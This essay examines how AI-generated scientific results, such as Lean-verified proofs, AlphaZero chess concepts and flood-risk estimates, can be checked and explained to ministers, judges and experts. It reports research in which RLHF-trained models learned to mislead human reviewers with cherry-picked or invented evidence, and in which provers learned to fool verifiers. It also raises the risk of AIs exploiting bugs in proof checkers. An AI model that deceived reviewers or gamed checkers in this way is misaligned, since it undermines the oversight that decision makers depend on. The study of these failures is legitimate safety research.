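The person who best understands an AI-generated result may be the wrong one to explain it to a finance minister. In two experiments by Pamela Hinds (1999), people with more expertise were worse at predicting how long beginners would take over a task, and techniques meant to correct their underestimates did little good. Hinds suggested that people with an intermediate level of skill might predict better. For a hydrology result, a ministry could have a recently trained hydrologist write the explanation and a senior one check it for errors. It could also ask the minister to repeat the explanation, to expose any misunderstanding that neither hydrologist had expected.

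### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Experts can sometimes learn from a machine that has no information about them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from inside the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

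When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with ones it had rejected. After each move *t*, they recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network as a list of numbers, *z*. They then searched for another list, *v*, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one throughout:

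v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from the rejected one. The search favoured versions of *v* with mostly zero entries, to keep each concept simple. For some concepts the inequality was reversed, because a plan can also work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they tried to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. With a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000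 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

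The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. Without any description of the concepts, they tried four puzzles for each one, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
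| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could profitably give up the queen a few moves later. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. This explanation is a good answer to van Fraassen's kind of question, "why g5 rather than e3?", but Schut and colleagues wrote it themselves because their method produces only examples.

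Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and some of their improvement may have come from realizing that the puzzles called for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The experiment also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

Even so, the grandmasters did learn from a machine that had no model of humans. The researchers supplied the information about the audience, using grandmasters' games to estimate what they already knew and borrowing the puzzle format from chess teachers. That favours the weak conclusion, at least for expert readers. Grandmasters already know the rules of chess, share AlphaZero's goal of winning and can study a position at length, whereas a finance minister couldn't learn soil mechanics from a dozen diagrams of embankments. An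 engineer might, but would then, like the grandmasters, recognize the pattern without being able to explain it to anyone else.

### Software with a model of the reader

The opposite approach is to build a detailed audience model into the explanation software. Liu and colleagues propose this and call it Contextualized Dynamic Explanations (CODEx). They claim that no writer can foresee every question readers will ask, so the software has to produce new text, charts and interactive displays as the conversation proceeds.

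One of their two scenarios concerns a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of diabetes. The general public would read about how coffee might affect the body's use of insulin and what that means for their coffee drinking. Doctors would see the size of the effect and its clinical implications, and researchers would see the methods and the biochemistry. In the other scenario, a security system finds a weakness in a company's network. The legal department wants to know whether the weakness breaks data protection law, and the IT department how an attacker could get in.

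The audience model would record readers' jobs, education, values, goals, prior knowledge and media habits. The software would update it from readers' questions and decide whether to simplify, elaborate or offer evidence. In the network scenario, a specialist program finds the weakness, and separate software, which holds the audience model, explains it. The same arrangement could leave the flood AI without any information about people.

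Liu and colleagues have not built or tested such a system. They list the main difficulties as open research questions: how to represent what a reader knows, which signals reliably show that someone has understood, and when partial understanding is good enough. They also note that the memory features of current chatbots may fail to distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand. Nobody yet knows whether CODEx would explain the slump better than a fixed page with separate headings for the engineer, the finance minister and the judge.

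Two parts of the plan would need care in a ministry. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers' trust might be one measure of success, but this could reward explanations that reassure people without informing them. They also want the software to steer readers back when a question strays from the purpose of the explanation. If the finance minister interrupted an account of the slump to ask whether the flood had contaminated the town's wells, the software might return to the slump and leave the most important question of the meeting unanswered.

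### Concepts that people do not have

An audience model helps only if someone can express the finding in terms the audience could learn. Carter doubts this will always be possible, because AI systems have no intrinsic reason to keep to human categories. Quantum mechanics and the theory of evolution each required scientists to adopt new basic concepts, and such changes used to take generations. Carter thinks AI could shorten them to years or months.

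He expects the problem to grow when AI systems form their own research communities. As an early sign, he cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some participants stopped using English, though he admits it had little to do with science. Besides software to explain machine findings, he wants tools to track where machine researchers' concepts depart from human ones.

Chess offers evidence for both sides. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its best play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), however, reports that researchers could accurately predict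 many human concepts from that program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. These findings are compatible because a network can hold both human and non-human concepts.

The grandmasters' progress is also evidence against Carter's view, since they learned some ideas that seem to have been missing from human play. But they saw only concepts that had passed the teachability test, and the discarded 97.6% may have included some that people could never learn. Carter also notes that chess has fixed rules, whereas a powerful scientific AI could change the concepts that people use to describe the world.

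Doctors prescribe metformin without fully knowing how it works, and ministers fund microchip factories without understanding quantum mechanics. The claim that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed" is therefore too strong if interpreting a discovery means grasping its concepts. Even when a discovery rests on a concept that nobody has, people may be able to describe its consequences in ordinary terms.

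Suppose the AI finds that embankments slump when a quantity combining grain sizes, past water levels and soil chemistry passes a limit, and engineers have no name for that quantity. The engineer could study examples on both sides of the limit, as the grandmasters did, and might eventually name the quantity, much as mathematicians are now writing human accounts of machine proofs. The finance minister would only need to know which other embankments are over the limit and what repairing them would cost. The judge would be in the most difficult position, because the company's lawyers have the right to challenge the evidence against it, and no witness could explain what the quantity means.

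## Acting on a checked result that nobody has understood

If embankments over the AI's limit kept slumping while the others held, a ministry could start repairing every embankment over the limit before any engineer knew what the limit measured. The first premise of the argument from the reader seems to rule this out, because it requires someone with authority to understand the finding first. Critics can reply that institutions constantly act on things they don't understand, as long as they have a test they trust.

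In medicine, regulators ask for evidence that a drug works and is acceptably safe, but they don't insist on knowing how it works. Doctors in Europe had prescribed metformin for about forty years by 1998, when a British study reported on overweight diabetic patients followed for roughly a decade. Those assigned to metformin had a death rate 36% lower than those who mainly received advice on diet. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the drug's effects, some in the liver and some in the gut, and still disagree about which ones matter.

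The researchers did not need to know the mechanism because they assigned treatments at random. Apart from treatment, the groups differed only by chance, and a statistician who knew nothing about the liver could calculate how much difference chance was likely to make.

But not knowing how metformin worked made another result from the same study hard to interpret. The study added metformin for some patients who already took a sulphonylurea, another kind of diabetes drug. Their death rate from diabetes-related causes was about twice that of patients who took the sulphonylurea alone. Many doctors attribute this to chance and still prescribe the two together, but nobody could determine whether they were right by working out what the combination should do in the body.

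Metformin is consistent with the premise as it stands, because the regulators knew what the trials had found, how sure they could be and which patients the findings concerned. They didn't need to know the mechanism to satisfy the premise. A hospital manager who buys whatever the regulator has approved is a better counterexample, because she may know only that the drug passed. Even then, somebody at the regulator understood the finding, and somebody at the hospital decided that approval would be enough. The premise therefore has to be revised to include thinking that people do in advance, when they choose a test and decide what should follow from a pass.

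### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof also covers a generalized version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The result passed a much stricter test than any drug trial before anyone could fully explain why it was true.

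Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, but no paper explaining the proof. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a paper would have run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge later called his original figure of more than 250,000 a joke.

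People or machines can use Lean to write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they understood it. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, like the two factors of a 300-digit number, but checking the factors takes one multiplication, while checking this proof meant going through about 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

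Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin's team used Lean to verify and simplify it. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

The kernel also provides an unusually good independent audit because it checks only whether each step follows from the previous ones. A confident tone or a familiar style might sway a human referee, but neither affects this check. Knowing a great deal about mathematicians would therefore not help an AI get a proof accepted, and a science-only AI could produce such a proof without any information about its readers.

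### How the proof passed

Mathematicians usually take months to accept a major proof (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), but they accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which certified the proof, relied on four questions from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

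| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match what mathematicians mean? | Used Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file and used two programs to compare it with Alpöge's theorem |
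| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

Anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory could repeat the check using the files and instructions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The checker nanoda took nearly 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded a third checker's limit on the number of steps but passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

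The communities used several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in the checkers that summer, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI try this unless asked to.

Breitner's response was con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. So Claude wrote one of the programs that checked Claude's proof. That would be worrying if the mathematicians had relied on con-leche alone, but they also used other checkers, several of which came from outside programmers, and Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's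 own proof.

### Proving the right thing

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena gives the example of a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a mistake that weakened a statement could make it much easier to prove than its author intended, and Lean would accept the proof.

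The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it takes two lines and uses definitions already in Mathlib. But to check the statement of one recent theorem about finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem.

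A proof about the embankment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers define "safe" as having less than a 1% chance of overtopping each year, and an AI proves from a model of the river that the embankment is safe. The proof would be valid even if the disused drain underneath was about to make the embankment collapse. Someone who knows what the minister means by "safe" has to read the definition before anyone acts on the proof.

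### A shorter proof and a longer guide

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it after five hours. A second edition, which Sernau's team intended to be readable, has about 300,000 lines.

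Letovsky, who would judge proofs partly by their size, regards complaints that AI proofs lack insight as moving the goalposts. Size does explain a lot, since the original was surely harder to read than either rewriting. But it can't be all that matters, because the compact edition is not the readable one. The kernels need only the compact edition, so the extra 224,000 lines in the longer one must be there for people.

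Even the readable edition is code. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical prose with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The first draft appeared the day after Alpöge's announcement and had 164 pages, which grew to 265 a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves using published theorems, and a main inequality called (M), which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes.

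The guide reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, and proves none of them outright. A mathematician with only the guide would therefore have an argument that the Riemann hypothesis is true if all thirteen hypotheses are. For now, the reason to believe all thirteen is the Lean code, which the same mathematician probably can't follow.

### Easy to check, hard to digest

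A certificate can be short and still explain nothing. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space at each point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always reverse the first. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with the AI model Claude Fable:

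F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). F therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. A patient student could confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it in another proof checker, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

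Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes checking the counterexample as an "extremely quick verification" of what looks like a "massive miracle". For a typical map of this kind, the determinant would be a polynomial with more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, but in the counterexample all of those terms cancel.

Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic, which is why F sends three points to one. But if the linear factor's root differs from the other two, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so it's clear which root belongs to which factor. That makes the multiplication reversible over short distances, which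 is what a non-zero determinant means.

The last step is to show that the pairs, after some restrictions, are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could confirm this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. The version for people is much longer than the certificate, as with the readable edition of the Riemann proof.

### Is a certified answer enough?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede respond to the AI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. They accept that Lean makes a result certain, but they think it certifies only an answer and leaves the mathematical problem unsolved. They distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use again. The two used to come together,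 because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Now an AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* points out that mathematicians value proofs partly because anyone can, in principle, go through one alone without taking anybody's word for it.

Thomas Hales takes a different view in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), where he cares most that mathematics is consistent and gives science and civilization something reliable to build on. He had good reason to care about reliability. When he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees said they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't fully check it, and he then led a project to formalize it. The proof was intelligible but not certain enough, which De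 Toffoli and Duede regard as at least as serious a failing as being certain but unintelligible.

The argument from trust is weaker than it looks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that no researcher can personally check every result, so mathematicians already take most theorems on trust. The Lean proof requires them to trust some software, but not Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument about ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls a theorem that was easy to prove once he had done the hard work of finding the right definitions. Someone who received only a certificate for it would have missed most of what was valuable. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to agree, since they write in their statement that they look forward to work explaining the new ideas in the Riemann proof.

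Ministers lose much less than mathematicians do when nobody understands a checked result. A minister can't follow a 265-page guide any better than 17 million lines of code, so she has to rely on her advisers either way, and Lean gives them better grounds for what they tell her. A warning in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) applies to her more directly. Cohn argues that when non-mathematicians pose a mathematical question, it probably isn't the one whose answer would help them most. If the minister asks about overtopping when the danger comes from a drain, a proof of the answer won't show her that she asked the wrong question.

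### Training an AI to be checkable

Most scientific arguments are not written in Lean, so somebody has to check them by reading. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a language model to write solutions that a weaker model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They used "legible" to mean only that readers can tell whether a solution is correct, whatever reasoning produced it.

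The strong model, or prover, solved school mathematics problems with known answers. The weak model, or verifier, gave each solution a score, *v*. In the ideal case, the pair would meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and *v* = 1 for all of them.
- Soundness: *v* = 0 for every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write.

To get closer to this, the researchers trained the two models in turns. They first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool.

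Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the training included the verifier, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct.

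The prover trained to write legible solutions was correct less often than the one trained only on answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% for the first prover and 80% for the second.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the accuracy loss that comes from making solutions easier to check by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions for a weak verifier without changing the answers. The original solutions were right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten ones 56.9%. In their version of the older method, which trains one model to do both jobs, the model was right 22.3% of the time. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

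These results are encouraging for a science-only AI because a weaker program took the place of human readers in training the prover, and the benefit still carried over to people. However, all the models had already learned from human writing. The method also has risks. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it could learn to get high scores with mostly wrong answers. In a small pilot study, which they say may be flawed, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes as its training went on.

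The training also requires problems with known answers. School mathematics has plenty of them, but nobody knows the true chance that a river will overtop its embankment.

### True, but what follows?

A certificate can settle whether a result is true, but not what it means for a decision. Suppose a minister responsible for digital security hears that an AI has proved a famous hypothesis about prime numbers in Lean. She wants to know whether banks have to replace their encryption, much of which relies on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into primes. The proof makes it practically certain that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help her answer this question.

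A cryptographer could tell the minister that the hypothesis gives no fast way to factor large numbers, and that experts had mostly assumed it was true anyway. So she can leave the banks alone for now. But the proof might contain a new method that helps with factoring, and nobody can rule that out without understanding at least the proof's main ideas. The minister therefore has an indirect interest in the intelligible proof that De Toffoli and Duede want, even though she will never read it.

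If officials supply a decision problem, an AI can also attach a certificate to a recommendation. The certificate could prove that raising the embankment has the lowest expected cost, given the officials' table of costs and losses and a 1 in 40 chance of flooding. The recommendation could still be wrong if the table is inaccurate.

### Which empirical results have certificates?

A proof checker could also confirm that "1 in 40" follows from the AI's model of the river, but not that the river behaves like the model. For claims about the world, the closest thing to a certificate is a test that people can carry out without understanding why the claim is true. These tests vary greatly in strength.

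| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers are factors of a third | Multiply them | Nothing |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Run the Lean checkers | Whether the Lean statement is the right one |
| Metformin lowers the death rate in certain patients | Randomized trial | Other patients and drug combinations |
| A drain is washing out soil | Dig and look | How soon the embankment will fail |
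| The river will overtop the embankment in 1 year in 40 | None that is quick enough | Most of the claim |

A result that nobody understands is easiest to act on when people can test it repeatedly. If an AI designs an alloy, a laboratory can make it and bend it until it breaks. The unnamed quantity that predicts slumps is also easy to test if there are enough embankments. Suppose a country has 2,000 of them, and the AI lists 40 as over the limit before the winter. If eight embankments then slump and six of them are on the list, the chance that a random list of 40 would include at least six of the eight is about one in a billion. The ministry would have good reason to repair the other 34 on the list, even if nobody knew what the quantity meant.

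As with metformin and the sulphonylurea, that evidence applies only while conditions stay similar. If the repairs used a new kind of clay that changed the soil chemistry, the old limit might no longer separate safe embankments from dangerous ones. Engineers might predict this if they understood the quantity, but with only the test they would have to wait for more slumps to find out.

Estimates of rare events at a single place are the hardest to check against outcomes. If the true yearly chance of overtopping were lower than the AI's figure of 1 in 40, officials could not reject that figure at the customary 5% level until the town had gone 119 years without a flood, and the river would have changed by then. They could instead withhold the last twenty years of river levels from the AI and see how well it predicts them. That test is easy to run and requires no knowledge of hydrology, but it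 mostly measures how well the AI predicts ordinary winters, because those twenty years are unlikely to include a flood high enough to overtop the embankment.

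## Who or what should supply the knowledge of the audience

When a result can't be checked quickly, as with the 1 in 40 chance of overtopping, the minister depends heavily on whoever presents it to her. If the science-only AI knows nothing about her, the translator could be a human expert, a fixed format, a second AI that models readers, or the minister herself, putting her own questions to the system. These translators differ in their speed, in the mistakes they make, and in how much they let a reader conclude from a result that looks convincing.

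### What a good impression is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep models of humans out of a machine that designs transit systems so that inspectors' approval would be strong evidence that a design is good. Some of that evidence could be lost if the machine modeled humans. Suppose the machine produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. The inspectors then approve 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so their approval raises the chance that a design is good from 10% to 50%.

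Now suppose someone tailors the presentation to these reviewers, using the maps, metrics and arguments they find most convincing. The designs stay the same, but 99% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones now look good to the reviewers.

| Presentation | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
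| Tailored to win approval | 99 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 15% |

Bayes' rule shows where the evidence went:

P(good | approved) / P(bad | approved) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad)]

The machine makes one good design for every nine bad ones under both presentations. Reviewers are nine times as likely to approve a good design as a bad one with the plain presentation, but only 1.65 times as likely with the tailored one. Total approvals rise from 180 to 639, so anyone who judged the machine by its approval rate would think it had improved greatly.

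A translator who knows which flaws reviewers tend to overlook can also make their approval more informative by pointing those flaws out. If reviewers then approved 99% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones, an approved design would be good 69% of the time. The effect of this knowledge depends on whether the translator is trying to win approval or to help the reviewers judge correctly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to win people's approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a program that predicted which answers people would approve. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and paid reviewers had three minutes to judge each one. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41.0% of the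 original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. The model barely became more accurate, but it learned to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence, although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone.

An institution can recover some of the lost evidence by giving auditors the raw result. Suppose a separate group of engineers examines the 639 approved transit designs without seeing the tailored presentation. If they pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, about 89 good and 54 bad designs remain, so 62% are good. This assumes that the engineers' mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. If both groups had learned from the same textbook and the engineers passed half of the bad designs, only 25% of the remaining designs would be good.

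Auditors also need time to use the raw result. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had three minutes and could read the original passage, but it ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for most people to read carefully in that time. Other readers, who had no time limit, had established which answers were correct. A minister with twenty minutes to read a flood file can therefore do almost no auditing, though a hydrologist with a month may audit it well.

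### Human experts

If civil servants and scientific advisers translate the results, they already know about the readers, so the science-only AI doesn't need that information. Experts can also notice a finding that falls outside the stated decision problem, such as arsenic near the town's wells.

The IPCC's climate assessments show how thorough and how slow human translation can be. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues) reports that the sixth assessment involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers between 2015 and 2023. The full assessment is about 8,000 pages long. The summary of its final synthesis report is 34 pages long, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same analysis.

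Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to check that each line agrees with the full report. The readers' representatives therefore help to write the summaries. Governments then find it hard to dispute sentences they have already accepted, a benefit that no audience model could supply. Buck and colleagues describe one of the IPCC's core functions as creating a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus", and warn that AI might do the scientific part very well while undermining the political part.

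The same procedure lets readers remove things they dislike. In 2014, governments deleted figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the full report kept the analysis. Anyone could still find the omission by comparing the two documents. A minister's adviser who leaves out an awkward finding may be harder to catch if nobody else has the file. An adviser who favours a policy can also steer the minister using only true findings, as the prosecutor steered the judge.

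Speed is a more serious problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 research papers in 228 hours. At that rate it would write about 19,000 in five years, roughly the length of the IPCC's shortest assessment cycle. The paper also reports that AI can produce plausible results faster than anyone can show them to be correct, so many of the 19,000 might not be worth reading, but somebody would still have to find the ones that were.

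Human experts already struggle to keep up with research by other humans. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites evidence that the number of studies in the IPCC's reports was equal to 60% of the indexed climate literature in the first assessment and about 15% in the sixth. Some of the fall may reflect stricter selection, but IPCC authors could also be missing important findings.

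Al Khourdajie proposes two ways for the IPCC to use AI while leaving judgement to experts. As a "producer", it would develop its own tools, for example to find relevant papers and map what they cover. As an "assessor", it would evaluate published analyses that others had made with AI. The assessor role seems better for an independent audit, because people who have spent years building a tool may be reluctant to reject its output. But a producer can inspect the tool and its settings, while an assessor may see only what the outside group published. An institution that wants both advantages could give the roles to separate staff.

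AI can also help experts without replacing them. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to interview researchers about their papers. They generated practice conversations from about 18,000 papers with press releases, then trained the models to ask for clarification and to ask how the work affects society. About 23% of the trained models' questions concerned effects on society, compared with 7–16% for the same models when they were only instructed to act as journalists. In a user study, computer science PhD students talked to an AI for ten minutes and then wrote a summary for the public. Most preferred the trained interviewer to a general-purpose AI.

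The students liked the arrangement, but that is only weak evidence that readers would understand the summaries better. Still, the arrangement would suit a ministry that uses a science-only AI. A hydrologist who had studied the flood file could answer the interviewer's questions, notice that "failed" needs explaining, and write the half page. The interviewer would need an audience model, though it would write nothing the minister reads.

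### Formats fixed in advance

Designers can build knowledge of readers into a format so that no one has to supply it again for each result. The best-known example in medicine is GRADE, a system for rating evidence, which an international group began developing in 2000. A GRADE summary-of-findings table usually covers no more than seven outcomes. For each one, it gives the risk with and without the treatment, the number of studies and participants, and a rating of the certainty of the evidence (high, moderate, low or very low).

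For the heart drug, one row would show 13 heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients without the drug and 11.5 with it. Other rows might show deaths and serious bleeding. The panel that commissions the table chooses these outcomes by how much they matter to patients, preferably before seeing the results. That choice is an audience model, and it is why the table can be useful to a doctor the panel and the AI know nothing about.

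Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, which reviewers can lower for any of five reasons. A science-only AI could deal with two of them, imprecision and disagreement between studies, since both show up in the numbers. It could perhaps learn to detect two more, biased methods and unpublished studies. The fifth is indirectness, meaning how far the people in the trials differ from the patients the decision concerns. The AI can't assess this until somebody describes those patients.

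Readers seem to benefit from summary-of-findings tables. In a small randomized trial that Sarah Rosenbaum and colleagues published in 2010, 93% of people whose review included a table answered a question about the main results correctly, compared with 44% of those whose review didn't. People with the table also found the key information in about 90 seconds instead of four minutes. The participants worked in health care, so someone like the minister might need more help.

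A fixed format takes a long time to design but is quick to fill in. It is also the easiest option to audit, because an auditor can compare each cell with the raw result and the AI has little freedom over wording or emphasis. However, it leaves out any finding that has no row, such as the disused drain. An "anything else" box could hold such findings, but someone would have to decide what belongs in it.

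### Readers who ask their own questions

Readers know more about their own concerns than any translator does, so an institution could let them question the system directly. The International Energy Agency has a chatbot for its *World Energy Outlook 2024*, and ChatClimate and ClimateQA answer questions using IPCC reports. Readers don't have to disclose their priorities beyond what their questions reveal.

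Buck and colleagues note that people already paste IPCC text into chatbots and ask what it means. They consider whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot that reproduces paragraphs word for word, which would mainly be a better search tool. Software that looks up passages before composing its own answer could be more flexible, but it could still misinterpret them.

A science-only AI also has difficulty with ordinary questions such as "Are we safe this winter?", because interpreting them requires knowing what people usually mean by "safe". The ministry could restrict the minister to a menu of questions, but that would bring back the problems of a fixed format. It could instead put a language model between the minister and the AI, but that would be a second AI, one with a model of people.

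Readers may also ask the wrong question. Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance is not enough*, tried to deal with this in a system that answers residents' questions about water quality. It sorts questions into four kinds, each with its own checklist. For a question about causes, the system checks whether the evidence covers other possible causes and whether the supposed cause came before the problem. If the minister asked why the embankment had slumped, a checklist like this could lead the software to look for a drain she had never heard of.

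The checklists revealed missing evidence for 61 of 84 questions, and a second search filled every gap for 45 of them. But human raters did not judge the resulting answers significantly more complete than those from a version without the checklists. Nakarmi and colleagues also found that standard relevance scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how complete people thought the answers were, so a relevant answer can still leave out what the reader needs.

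The system answers quickly, but each exchange uses some of the minister's twenty minutes. Her staff could question it for her, but they would then be acting as human translators. For an audit, the ministry could keep a log of the conversation and let people with different interests question an identical copy of the system. The residents' lawyer, for example, would probably ask about the drain even if the minister had not.

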